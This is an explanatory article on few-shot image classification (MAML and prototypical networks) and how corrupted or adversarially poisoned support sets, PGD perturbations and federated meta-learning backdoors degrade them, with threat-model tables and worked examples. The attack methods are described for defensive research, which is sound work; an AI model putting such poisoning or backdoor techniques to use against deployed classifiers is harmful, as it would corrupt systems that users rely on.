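# Three few-shot learning baselines and their robustness to corrupted support sets: model-agnostic meta-learning, prototypical networks and relation networks

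## Few-shot classification, support sets and the ways they can be corrupted

Few-shot classification teaches a classifier new categories from a handful of labelled examples each, usually five and sometimes one. An ordinary image classifier needs hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures per category. For a rare bird species or an uncommon skin disease, nobody may have that many, and where the pictures exist, someone still has to label them. A few-shot classifier first trains on other categories, for which pictures are plentiful, so that it can learn a new one quickly. Researchers call this meta-learning. The classifier still depends heavily on the few examples of the new category, so one bad picture among them, whether an attacker planted it or someone mislabelled it, can change what it learns.

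### Episodes, support sets and query sets

Most work in the field follows a format that Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*. They argued that training conditions should match test conditions, so a classifier that will have to learn from five pictures per class should also train on five pictures per class. They therefore divided training into episodes, each a small task. For each episode, they picked C classes at random and took K labelled pictures of each as the support set. The classifier uses these to label a query set of other pictures from the same classes, and training updates its parameters based on its errors on the queries.

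A task with C classes and K support pictures per class is a C-way K-shot task. The two standard ones are 5-way 1-shot, with 5 support images in all, and 5-way 5-shot, with 25. (The letters vary between papers. Vinyals and colleagues write N-way k-shot for the same thing.)

A classifier with parameters θ gives a probability P_θ(y | x, S) that query x has label y, given the support set S. Meta-training searches for the θ that maximizes the sum of log P_θ(y | x, S) over the queries, on average over many episodes. Every prediction is conditioned on S, and only S defines what each label means within an episode. The classes are numbered 1 to C, and number 3 may be a dog in one episode and a ship in the next.

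In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) meta-trained on 40,000 episodes for 5-shot tasks and 60,000 for 1-shot tasks, with 16 queries per class, and then averaged accuracy over 600 test episodes. The test episodes use classes that never occurred in meta-training, as Larochelle (2018) illustrates in *Thoughts on Progress Made and Challenges Ahead in Few-Shot Learning*. High accuracy therefore means that the classifier can learn new classes, not just remember old ones.

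Random guessing has an expected accuracy of 1/C in a C-way task, which is 20% for 5 classes and 5% for 20. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) found in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* that a strong attack can push accuracy below chance, since an attacker can steer a classifier towards wrong answers rather than just confuse it.

Few-shot methods differ in how they use the support set. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) takes a few training steps on it, prototypical networks average the features of each class, and relation networks score each query against each class with a learned comparison module.

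### miniImageNet and CUB

Two image collections recur in the experiments. One is miniImageNet, which Vinyals and colleagues built from the much larger ImageNet. It has 60,000 colour images of 84 × 84 pixels, with 600 images in each of 100 classes. Vinyals and colleagues trained on 80 classes and tested on the other 20. Later work uses 64 classes for meta-training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, a split that both Chen and colleagues and Oldewage and colleagues credit to Ravi and Larochelle's *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning* (2017). The validation classes are used to choose which state of the classifier to keep, so that the test classes play no part in the choice. The 20 test classes allow 15,504 different 5-way tasks, and each class appears in 3,876 of them. To make the classifier fail consistently on one class, an attacker therefore has to succeed whichever four other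 classes appear with it.

The second collection, CUB, contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, or about 59 per species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe it in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. Few-shot researchers usually split it into 100 classes for meta-training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. Classifying its images requires fine distinctions, such as those between similar species of sparrow, whereas miniImageNet mixes quite unrelated objects.

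Caltech (2011) warns on CUB's dataset page that the test images may overlap with ImageNet's training images, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have trained on some of them. This warning also applies to *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a detector of poisoned support sets and, for CUB, initialized part of it with ImageNet weights.

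### Query attacks, support poisoning and poisoned meta-training

An attacker can target a few-shot classifier at three points. Oldewage and colleagues write the classifier as f(x, g(S)), where g is the adaptation that turns the support set S into settings for the task, and f applies these settings to a query x. In a query attack, the attacker leaves S alone and looks for a small change δ that makes the loss (the numerical measure of error) of f(x + δ, g(S)) as large as possible. That input then gets a wrong label, but other inputs are unaffected.

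In support poisoning, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the support set S to maximise the loss of f(x, g(S + δ)) over a set of queries, without changing the queries themselves. Every later prediction in the task uses the corrupted adaptation, including predictions on images the attacker has never seen.

A "test-time attack" on a few-shot classifier can mean either support poisoning or a query attack. Support poisoning takes place at what the literature calls meta-test time, after meta-training has ended, but the altered images serve as training data for the new task. An attack counts as support poisoning if the altered images end up in the support set, however they were made. For example, Oldewage and colleagues' swap attack produces images with an ordinary query attack and then inserts them into the support set.

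The third point of attack is earlier, in the data or updates used for meta-training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020) studied four users who jointly meta-train one model without sharing their pictures. One user is an attacker who sends a single poisoned update, which trains the shared model to classify pictures of a "backdoor" class, marked with a small added pattern, as a target class. The other users then adapt the model to their own tasks with correctly labelled examples.

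This honest adaptation did not remove the backdoor. After 500 fine-tuning steps on clean examples without the backdoor classes, the model still assigned more than 80% of the marked pictures to the target class on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. On miniImageNet, it did so for about 50% of the marked pictures that the attacker had not trained on, compared with 20% expected by chance. Accuracy on other classes had dropped by about one percentage point on Omniglot and by ten on miniImageNet, so an attentive user might have noticed a problem on miniImageNet. The setting favours the attacker, who is one of only four participants and magnifies the poisoned update before sending it. The model also used Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML.

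Shared image encoders pose the same problem on a larger scale, since many applications now build on one pretrained network. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) lists attacks that poison an encoder's unlabelled pretraining images and others that alter its parameters directly. Methods that inspect support sets are suited to detecting support poisoning, but they cannot catch these attacks, which leave the support set clean.

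### Why one image matters

One bad example makes up 20% of its class's support set at five shots and all of it at one shot, where there is no second example to compare it with. In the full miniImageNet dataset, which has 600 images per class, one bad image would be less than 0.2% of its class.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, argue that this scarcity makes an adapted few-shot classifier more vulnerable to poisoning, because it learns from a few examples in a few steps. Conventional deep networks train on large datasets over many passes, so a few poisoned images can hardly affect the final model as a whole, though attackers have changed individual predictions. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Koh and Liang, who altered one training image of a large classifier and flipped its prediction on one chosen test image in 57% of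 cases. In few-shot classification, an attacker who changes a few support images can lower accuracy on all unseen images of a class, or on all classes together.

The support set is also the part of the system that outsiders are most likely to supply. The developer meta-trains the model once on their own data, but each new task brings new support examples, which may come from users. Tan and colleagues consider an attacker who slips altered images into the collection from which a victim draws the examples for a task. The victim has no reason to suspect the images.

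### What a threat model must state

A claim that a classifier is robust, or that a detector works, means little without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. The general vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For support sets, a threat model consists of five items.

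An attacker may want to lower accuracy on all queries or to make the classifier fail on only one class. Overall accuracy can hide the second kind of attack, since a 5-way classifier that gets one class entirely wrong and the rest entirely right still scores 80%. The attacker may also try to make one class fail by altering another. Xu and colleagues test attacks that change pictures of, say, dogs to spoil the recognition of cats. A classifier with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains the chosen pattern, so accuracy on clean queries may not reveal the attack.

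Describing a corrupted support set requires both the share of examples changed and how the changes are distributed across classes. Tan and colleagues replace all five examples of one class in a 5-way 5-shot task, which is 20% of the support set. In their main test, Oldewage and colleagues also change 20% of the examples, but they spread the changes over all classes, so four fifths of each class stays clean. A defence that relies on a clean majority within each class could help in the second case but not in the first, where the attacked class has no clean examples left.

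Limits on the size of each change are meant to keep the altered picture looking like the original. Without such a limit, an attacker could replace the original with any picture.

If the attacker changes only pixels, a person who checks the labels will find all of them correct. If the attacker can also change labels, a picture of a cat may be labeled as a dog. An honest annotator can make the same error by accident.

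A white-box attacker has the full model, including its gradients. An attacker without that access can prepare the images on a substitute model and hope that they also work on the real one. Papers that use the label "white-box" differ on what data the attacker has. Xu and colleagues' attacker has the support set but not the queries, so it uses the error on the clean support images in place of the error on the queries. Oldewage and colleagues let the attacker use one set of queries and then measure the damage on others. Tan and colleagues' attacker does not know which other classes will be in the task, so it draws new ones at every step of the optimisation.

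The table lists four threat models for support poisoning. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses the most permissive one, in which the attacker may alter the images and labels of up to T support examples in any way, as long as the numbers of classes and shots stay the same.

| | Goal | Examples changed | Largest change to a pixel, as a share of its range | Labels | Knowledge of the model |
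|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | General failure, or failure on one class | Up to 10 of 25 | About 3% on miniImageNet | Unchanged | Full |
| Tan and colleagues | Failure on one class | All 5 of that class | About 1% to 5% | Unchanged | Full |
| Oldewage and colleagues | General failure | A fifth of each class in the main test, up to all in others | 5% in the main test, more in others | Unchanged | Full, or only of a substitute model |
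| *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* | As many wrong predictions as possible | Any T | No limit | Can change | Full |

A guarantee against the attacker in the last row would also cover the other three for the same number of changed examples, as well as blurred or mislabelled pictures. That breadth makes it hard to give. Testing a detector only against the attacker in the second row doesn't show whether it would catch a single altered picture or a wrong label.

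### Projected gradient descent and the epsilon bound

All three groups that limit the size of the change use versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). In training, the gradient shows how to adjust the network's parameters so that the error falls. PGD holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the error. The attacker moves all pixels a little in that direction, so each step increases the error, despite the word "descent" in the name. The attacker then sets any pixel that has moved too far from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range (the "projection") and repeats the procedure.

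The perturbation bound, epsilon (ε), is the largest absolute change the attacker may make to any pixel value. This limits the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation but not the number of pixels that change. A miniImageNet picture contains 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 colour values, and the attacker may shift every one of them by the full ε. Many tiny shifts, all in the harmful direction, can add up to a large effect inside the network. Their direction matters much more than their size. When Xu and colleagues added random noise within the same bound to support images, it hardly affected MAML.

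Support poisoning requires a longer gradient computation. The attacker needs to work out how the query error depends on the adapted classifier, and then how that classifier depends on each support pixel. For prototypical networks, the second part runs through the backbone (the network that turns images into features) and an average. For MAML, it runs back through every training step on the support set. The plain form of the method therefore requires white-box access.

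Values of ε from different papers are hard to compare directly because the papers scale pixels differently. Xu and colleagues use 8/255 on miniImageNet, where pixels run from 0 to 255 before scaling, and treat a change of that size as unnoticeable. Oldewage and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1 and state that their ε = 0.1 stands for 10% of the range. They call the changes in some of their tests on photographs, which use ε = 0.3, "mostly imperceptible". That description is generous, since the bound is about ten times that of Xu and colleagues. Some attacks have no fixed bound, such as the second attack Tan and colleagues add, after Carlini and Wagner, which penalises large changes without forbidding them.

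A successful PGD attack proves that a damaging change exists within the bound. If PGD fails, a better search might still find such a change, so high accuracy under PGD is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

### A running example

A small task with made-up numbers lets the reader follow each method by hand. The task has two classes with three support examples each. Every embedding, the output of the backbone, is a single number, although real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of components.

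| | Class A | Class B | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean support set | 0, 1, 2 | 6, 7, 8 | 2.5 |
| Corruption 1 | 0, 1, −10 | 6, 7, 8 | 2.5 |
| Corruption 2 | 0, 1, 22 | 6, 7, 8 | 2.5 |

Both corruptions move the same example, A's support at 2, in embedding space. Corruption 1 moves it to −10, away from class B, and corruption 2 moves it to 22, past class B. The attacker cannot set an embedding directly and can only move it by making small changes to the image's pixels. The bound ε limits those pixel changes but not how far the embedding moves.

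## Model-agnostic meta-learning: adapting by gradient steps on the support set

Model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, trains on each new task by running a few steps of gradient descent on the support set, then uses the resulting network to label the queries. Five steps on 25 pictures is very little training for a network that starts from random values. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, therefore used meta-training to find starting values from which a few steps are enough. They called the method model-agnostic because it works with any network that gradient descent can train.

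### The inner loop and the outer loop

All tasks share one set of starting parameters, θ. Each round of meta-training draws a small batch of episodes. For each episode i, the inner loop starts from θ and computes the loss on the support set Sᵢ. In classification, this is the cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. The inner loop then moves the parameters a short way against the gradient of this loss, with step size α:

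θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇θ L(θ; Sᵢ)

The result, θ′ᵢ, is a network adapted to episode i. If there are several inner steps, each starts where the previous one ended. In the notation f(x, g(S)) from the previous section, g(S) is θ′ᵢ.

The adapted network now labels the queries Qᵢ of the same episode. Its loss on them, L(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ), measures how well the adaptation carries over to pictures outside the support set. The outer loop adds up these query losses over the batch and updates the starting point, with a step size β of its own:

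θ ← θ − β ∇θ Σᵢ L(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ)

The loss in this formula depends on the adapted parameters, but the update changes θ. The outer gradient therefore measures how changing the starting point would change the loss after adaptation. Training then discards every θ′ᵢ, and the next round begins from the new θ. The objective does not include the loss at θ itself, before adaptation.

For miniImageNet, Finn and colleagues used five inner steps of size 0.01 and 15 queries per class. They ran 60,000 outer updates, each using four episodes for 1-shot tasks or two for 5-shot tasks. For 5-way Omniglot, they trained with a single inner step of size 0.4.

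"Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks" offers two interpretations of this training. The network may learn features that suit many tasks, so that a new task needs little more than an adjustment of the last layer. Or training may make the loss on new tasks very sensitive to the parameters, so that a small change in the right direction brings a large improvement. If the second interpretation is right, bad support examples could do a lot of harm by moving the parameters even slightly in the wrong direction.

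### The second-order term and the first-order approximation

The starting point θ enters the inner-loop formula twice. It is the point from which the step departs, and it also determines the support gradient, and so the step itself. For one inner step, the chain rule gives

∇θ L(θ′; Q) = (I − αH) ∇L(θ′; Q)

On the right, ∇L(θ′; Q) is the ordinary gradient of the query loss at the adapted parameters, and I is the identity matrix. H is the Hessian of the support loss at θ, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the support gradient changes as θ changes. With several inner steps, the formula has one factor (I − αH) for each step, as *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) shows.

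A network with 30,000 parameters has a Hessian with 900 million entries. Software computes the product of the Hessian and a vector without building the Hessian itself, using an additional backward pass through the network. The computation still stores the intermediate results of every inner step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Min MAML*, a reimplementation of the method, recomputing these results instead of storing them reduced GPU memory use by up to 80% and increased running time by about 20%.

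First-order MAML leaves out the term αH. It computes the query gradient at θ′ and applies it to θ, as if any change in θ changed θ′ by the same amount. In Finn and colleagues' miniImageNet experiments, this changed accuracy little, from 48.70% to 48.07% for 1-shot tasks and from 63.11% to 63.15% for 5-shot tasks, and made the network computation about 33% faster. Their partial explanation is that ReLU networks are locally almost linear, so most second derivatives may be close to zero.

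The first-order approximation did worse than full MAML when Nichol and colleagues ran Finn's code on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot tasks, reaching 89.4% accuracy against 95.8%. They used the same settings for both versions, and separate tuning might have narrowed the gap. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) points out that the first-order gradient has an irremovable bias relative to the true gradient.

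Nichol and colleagues also explained why the first-order version works. For small inner steps, they split the average MAML gradient into two parts. One part lowers a single network's average loss over all tasks. The other moves the starting point towards places where gradients from different batches of the same task point in similar directions, so that a step on one batch also lowers the loss on another. First-order MAML contains both parts, with half as much weight on the second.

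In Omniglot experiments, first-order MAML lost accuracy when the examples used to compute its final gradient overlapped with those used in the inner loop. An implementation therefore has to keep support and query images separate.

The computation needed for second derivatives still influences which method people choose. *Learning to Adapt* (2026), which trains controllers for systems with uncertain parameters, cites this computation as a reason to use Reptile instead of MAML. Reptile trains on one task for several steps, then moves θ part of the way towards the resulting parameters.

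### Adapting to a new task at test time

The outer loop runs only during meta-training. For a new task, the classifier copies θ, updates the copy with inner gradient steps on the new support set, labels the queries and discards the copy. These steps need only first derivatives. Finn and colleagues took ten steps at test time on miniImageNet, twice as many as in training, so a 5-way 5-shot task requires ten forward and ten backward passes over 25 images. Each query then needs one forward pass.

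Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, report that model-agnostic meta-learning took an average of 0.37 seconds at test time for a 5-way 5-shot task with one query on an NVIDIA Titan Xp graphics card. Training with the first-order approximation doesn't reduce this time, because the model still adapts in the same way at test time.

A detector that checks a support set by leaving out each of the 25 examples in turn and adapting again would take about nine seconds per task at the speed Raghu and colleagues measured. A white-box attacker who poisons the support set needs more computation, because every update of the pixels requires another backward pass through all the inner steps.

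### Which layers the support set changes

The inner loop can change every parameter in the network. Raghu and colleagues investigated how much it changes the head, which is the last layer and turns features into class scores, and the body, which is everything before it. The head has to change because the numbering of the classes differs between episodes. The body might also change a lot, which they called rapid learning, or its features might already suit the new task, which they called feature reuse.

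They trained MAML on miniImageNet with Finn's four-layer convolutional network, using three random seeds. At test time, they froze one layer after another so that the inner loop could not change them. Freezing all four convolutional layers, the network's body, lowered 1-shot accuracy from 46.9% to 46.3% and 5-shot accuracy from 63.1% to 61.0%. They describe this as hardly any effect. That is fair for 1-shot accuracy, but the 5-shot loss of two points is several times the reported spread of about half a point, so adapting the body does contribute something.

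A second experiment compared each layer's output before and after adaptation using canonical correlation analysis, a similarity measure that runs from 0 for unrelated representations to 1 for identical ones. The body's layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. This pattern was already present after 10,000 of the 30,000 training iterations.

Raghu and colleagues then simplified the method. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") adapts only the head, both in training and at test time. NIL ("no inner loop") removes the head after training. To classify a query, it weights each support example's label by the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between that example's feature vector and the query's.

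| What the support set changes at test time | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Head only, after normal MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Head only, in training too (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| No layer, comparison of features (NIL, after ANIL training) | 48.0% | 62.2% |

The head still mattered during training. A network trained without one, using the NIL comparison from the start, reached a 5-shot accuracy of 43.0%, about the same as the 43.2% for a network with random, untrained features.

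In these results, MAML behaves more like the methods that compare embeddings than its formulas suggest. On miniImageNet, it mostly uses the support set to fit a new head on top of nearly fixed features. A corrupted picture should therefore affect the result mainly through its own embedding, which the body computes before any adaptation. If so, a detector could inspect embeddings from the starting network and skip the inner loop. ANIL also cut the time per 5-way 5-shot task from 0.37 to 0.076 seconds, which makes repeated adaptation more practical for a detector that only needs to change the head.

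This inference may not hold under attack, because Raghu and colleagues measured adaptation on clean support sets. An attacker who optimises pixels through the whole inner loop looks for pictures with unusual gradients, and these pictures might change the body more than ordinary ones do.

Feature reuse also depends on the tasks. *BOIL* (2020) reversed ANIL by freezing the head in the inner loop and updating only the body, which forces the features to change. It outperformed MAML when the test tasks came from a different domain than the training tasks. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) kept MAML unchanged but altered the training tasks. When these required large changes in the features, MAML made them, at least in small fully connected networks. A survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still describes MAML as learning reusable features, with first layers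 that barely change. That description is well supported for miniImageNet, but it would need to be tested again for a model that trains on everyday objects and then has to adapt to medical scans.

### How batch normalisation lets queries influence one another

Finn's network contains batch normalisation layers, which keep the features within a stable range during training. For each feature channel, each layer computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all pictures in the current batch, replaces each value v with (v − μ)/σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The output for one picture therefore depends on the others in its batch. Ordinary classifiers have this dependence only in training, because at test time they use running averages of μ and σ saved during training.

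The original MAML implementation kept no running averages for batch normalization and always used the statistics of the current batch, as *How to train your MAML* (2018) explains. At test time, the queries form a batch, so the predicted label of one query can depend on the other queries in the batch. This makes the classifier transductive, whereas a non-transductive classifier labels each query using only the support set and that query.

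Bronskill, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *TaskNorm*, measured how much the accuracy of first-order MAML depends on this. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet, accuracy was 59.7% when all the queries of a task came in one batch. It fell to 30.3% when they came one at a time and to 27.2% when they came one class at a time, where chance is 20%. On 5-way 1-shot Omniglot, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 21.6%.

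The one-class result probably arises because, when a batch contains only dogs, the mean that the layer subtracts includes much of what makes them recognisable as dogs. A batch with equal numbers from each class keeps the differences between classes, but it also gives the classifier information about the task that it would not have in most applications.

The size of the drop partly reflects a mismatch, because the network had trained on full, balanced batches. *Information Theoretic Meta Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2020) argues that training and testing should use the same scheme. Bronskill and colleagues also trained versions with other schemes, and these show what a non-transductive MAML can achieve on the same 5-way 5-shot tasks:

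| Source of the mean and standard deviation for a query | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All queries in the batch (original MAML) | 59.7% |
| Running averages from meta-training | 20.2% |
| The query alone (instance normalisation) | 54.3% |
| The support set alone (MetaBN) | 58.6% |
| A learned blend of support set and query (TaskNorm-I) | 58.7% |

With running averages, MAML performs at chance because all tasks share one set of averages. *How to train your MAML* proposes keeping separate averages for each inner step. The two schemes based on the support set score only about one point below the original, a small loss in exchange for predictions that don't depend on the other queries.

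Batch normalisation complicates robustness tests. The previous section described a query attack as harmless to all other inputs, but this isn't strictly true in the original MAML code, where an altered query changes μ and σ for its whole batch. Measuring failure on one class by submitting only queries of that class would give very low accuracy even without an attack. Clean and attacked accuracy are comparable only if the query batches have the same size and mix of classes.

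During the inner loop, the support pictures are also normalised together as a separate batch, so one corrupted picture changes the normalised features and gradients of the 24 clean ones. MetaBN also uses the support set's mean and standard deviation to normalise the queries. This removes the dependence between queries, but it lets a corrupted support picture affect every prediction through the normalisation statistics as well as through the adapted weights. Bronskill and colleagues tested only clean support sets, so their results don't show how much damage this can do.

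### How a corrupted example enters the update

With n support examples and one inner step, the adapted parameters are

θ′ = θ − (α/n) Σⱼ gⱼ

where gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on example j. (This treats the examples as independent and so ignores batch normalisation.) Every example has the same weight, 1/25 in a 5-way 5-shot task and 1/5 in a 5-way 1-shot task. The weight does not limit an example's influence, because gradients differ in length, and one long gradient can outweigh many short ones. The formula has no step that compares the examples with each other or discounts an odd one.

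The inner loop's update to the head depends on both the support pictures and their labels. Let h be the feature vector of a support picture and p the probability that the network gives to a class. For a linear head with cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the weights of the labelled class is (p − 1)h, and for any other class it is ph. The inner loop subtracts these gradients, so it moves the weights of the labelled class towards h and those of the other classes away from it. In a 5-way task where the network initially gives each class a probability of 0.2, the weights of the labelled class move four times as far as those of each other class.

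A wrong label changes which class's weights move towards the feature vector h. If someone labels a dog as a cat, the cat weights move towards dog features, and the dog weights move away from them. An adversarial perturbation changes h but leaves the label correct. If an attacker perturbs a picture of a cat, the cat weights move towards the picture's new position in feature space, which may be among the dog features.

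More gradient steps may not fix this. As the network fits the clean examples, p approaches 1 for their labels and their gradients shrink. An example that conflicts with the rest keeps a large error, and therefore a large gradient, for longer.

A short calculation gives the effect of each example on the queries. If g_Q is the gradient of the query loss at θ, then for a small step

L(θ′; Q) ≈ L(θ; Q) − (α/n) Σⱼ gⱼ · g_Q

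A support example helps when the dot product of its gradient with the query gradient, gⱼ · g_Q, is positive, and does harm when it is negative. The analysis by Nichol and colleagues implies that meta-training looks for starting points where these products are large and positive for clean examples. Support poisoning alters pixels to make the products negative. Someone screening a support set cannot compute them directly, because g_Q depends on the query labels.

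Other researchers have trained MAML adversarially to find a more robust starting point. The section on making predictions withstand a corrupted support set describes this work.

### The running example under MAML

For the task with six one-number embeddings, let the adapted classifier be f(x) = w(x − 4), where x is the embedding. The label y is −1 for class A and +1 for class B, and a query goes to A if f(x) is negative and to B if it is positive. Starting from w = 0, one inner step of size a reduces the mean of (f(x) − y)²/2.

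At w = 0, each support example has the gradient −y(x − 4). The step subtracts a times the average gradient, so the new w is a times the average of y(x − 4). On clean data, y(x − 4) is 4, 3 and 2 for A's examples at 0, 1 and 2, and 2, 3 and 4 for B's examples at 6, 7 and 8. The average is 3, so w = 3a.

| | Clean | Corruption 1 | Corruption 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of A's third example | 2 | −10 | 22 |
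| Its contribution | 2 | 14 | −18 |
| Sum over all six examples | 18 | 30 | −2 |
| w after one step | 3a | 5a | −a/3 |
| f at the query, x = 2.5 | −4.5a | −7.5a | +0.5a |
| Label for the query | A | A | B |

Corruption 1 moves the example a long way in the direction that agrees with its label, so w grows and the query's score moves further towards A. Corruption 2 places an example labelled A far into B's side. Its contribution of −18 outweighs the +16 from the five clean examples, so w changes sign. This flips the prediction for the query and every other input, so B's own examples at 6, 7 and 8 are now classified as A. The reversal happens once the third example moves past 20.

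A wrong label does less damage here. If A's third example stays at 2 but is labelled B, it contributes −2 instead of 2. Then w = 7a/3, and the model still assigns the query to A. In this model, the harm an example can do grows with its distance from 4, and a mislabelled example near the boundary has little effect.

More inner steps wouldn't fix the classifier under corruption 2. For any step size small enough for gradient descent to converge, w stays negative and settles at about −0.005, compared with 0.31 on clean data.

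The example also shows the effect of the second-order term. On clean data, a small change in the starting value of w changes the adapted value by 1 − 9.67a times that amount, where 9.67 is the average of (x − 4)² and serves as the Hessian. First-order MAML replaces this factor with 1. The approximation is close at a = 0.01, where the true factor is 0.90, but at a = 0.1 the true factor is 0.03 and the first-order gradient is about 30 times too large.

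This toy example sets the starting point by hand, whereas MAML would learn it. It also fixes the boundary at 4 and the embeddings, which the real inner loop may change. A different start can change the outcome. From w = 0.1 with a = 0.01, one step on corruption 2 gives w = 0.034, and the model still assigns the query to A. But a positive start assumes that A is always the class labelled −1. Real episodes number their classes at random, and if the two labels here swapped in half of the episodes, a positive start would favour the wrong class in that half. By symmetry, the best starting value would then be zero after all.

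## Prototypical networks: comparing queries with class averages

A prototypical network represents each class by its prototype, the average embedding of the class's support examples, and gives every query the label of the nearest prototype. The backbone stays fixed after meta-training, so a new task requires only one average per class and no inner loop. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced the method in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, arguing that a classifier with so few examples should be very simple because a flexible one would overfit. On 5-way miniImageNet tasks, it reached 49.4% accuracy with one shot and 68.2% with five, compared with the 48.7% and 63.1% that Finn and colleagues reported for MAML. These results aren't fully comparable, because the prototypical networks were trained on episodes with 20 or 30 classes.

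### From support set to prediction

The backbone f, with parameters θ, turns an image x into an embedding f(x), which for miniImageNet is a vector of 1,600 numbers. If class k has the support images x₁ to x_K, its prototype is

c_k = (1/K) Σⱼ f(xⱼ)

For a query x, the network computes the squared Euclidean distance to each prototype, which is the sum of the squared differences between their components. A softmax then turns the negative distances into probabilities that add up to 1:

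P(y = k | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − c_k‖²) / Σₗ exp(−‖f(x) − cₗ‖²)

The sum in the denominator runs over all C classes. Because the distances are exponents, a class whose squared distance is smaller than another's by 1 is 2.7 times as probable, and one whose squared distance is smaller by 10 is about 22,000 times as probable.

The training loss for a query of class k is the cross-entropy, as in MAML, which here becomes

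J(θ) = ‖f(x) − c_k‖² + log Σₗ exp(−‖f(x) − cₗ‖²)

Lowering the first term moves the query towards its own prototype, and lowering the second moves it away from the prototypes, especially the nearest. Training averages this loss over the queries in an episode and updates θ by gradient descent. The gradient passes through both the support and query embeddings, so the backbone learns embeddings whose averages separate the classes.

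Snell and colleagues' pseudocode has a slip in the line that computes the prototype. It divides by the number of classes in the episode instead of the number of support examples per class. In a 20-way 5-shot episode, code that follows it would shrink every prototype to a quarter of its proper length.

At test time, a 5-way 5-shot task needs one forward pass over the 25 support images and one for each query. Leave-one-out checks then take little extra compute. Without example j, the prototype of its class is (K·c_k − f(xⱼ))/(K − 1), which a detector can compute from the stored embeddings. This assumes that the backbone's batch normalisation uses fixed statistics, so that removing one image doesn't change the embeddings of the others. The check is impossible with one shot, because removing the only example leaves no prototype.

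### A linear classifier in embedding space

Writing z for the query's embedding f(x) and expanding the square gives

−‖z − c_k‖² = −z·z + 2c_k·z − c_k·c_k

The term −z·z is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is a linear function of z,

w_k·z + b_k, with w_k = 2c_k and b_k = −‖c_k‖²

This is the same kind of head that an ordinary classifier has, but its weights come directly from the prototypes instead of gradient descent. The boundary between two classes is a flat surface halfway between their prototypes, at right angles to the line joining them. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) points out that the classifier is linear in the embedding but not in the image. Snell and colleagues suspected that a linear head is enough because the backbone can learn all the non-linearity the task requires.

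A corrupted prototype changes both w_k and b_k, so it can tilt and shift every boundary of its own class, but it doesn't affect the boundaries between other classes. In MAML, however, each support example changes the head's weights for all classes. An attacker might alter pictures of dogs to spoil the recognition of cats, as in one of Xu and colleagues' attacks. Against a prototypical network, this can therefore succeed only by moving the dog prototype so that cat queries are classified as dogs.

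### Squared Euclidean and cosine distance

Earlier work, including that of Vinyals and colleagues, compared embeddings by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). Snell and colleagues found that squared Euclidean distance did much better. With 20-way 5-shot training episodes, prototypical networks reached 68.2% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with squared Euclidean distance and 51.5% with cosine distance.

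Snell and colleagues conjectured that cosine distance performed poorly mainly because, unlike squared Euclidean distance, it is not a Bregman divergence. For any Bregman divergence, the mean of a set of points is the point with the smallest total distance to the set, so the prototype is the best single representative of its support examples. With squared Euclidean distance, the classifier also amounts to modelling each class as a round Gaussian cloud centred on its prototype, with the same width for all classes.

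Oreshkin, Rodriguez and Lacoste (2018) tested a simpler explanation in *TADAM*. They multiplied the distances by a factor α before the softmax and chose α on the validation classes. This raised accuracy with cosine distance from about 54% to 68%, close to the 68% to 69% of their Euclidean version. The backbone and training procedure were the same, and several learning rates gave similar results, so the gap between cosine and Euclidean distance was almost certainly due to their different scales.

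Scale matters because cosine distances lie only between 0 and 2. Even if a query points in exactly the same direction as its own prototype and away from all the others, the softmax gives the right class a probability of at most 65% among 5 classes and 28% among 20. The loss therefore stays high for queries that the network already places perfectly. Multiplying the distances by a large enough factor removes this limit.

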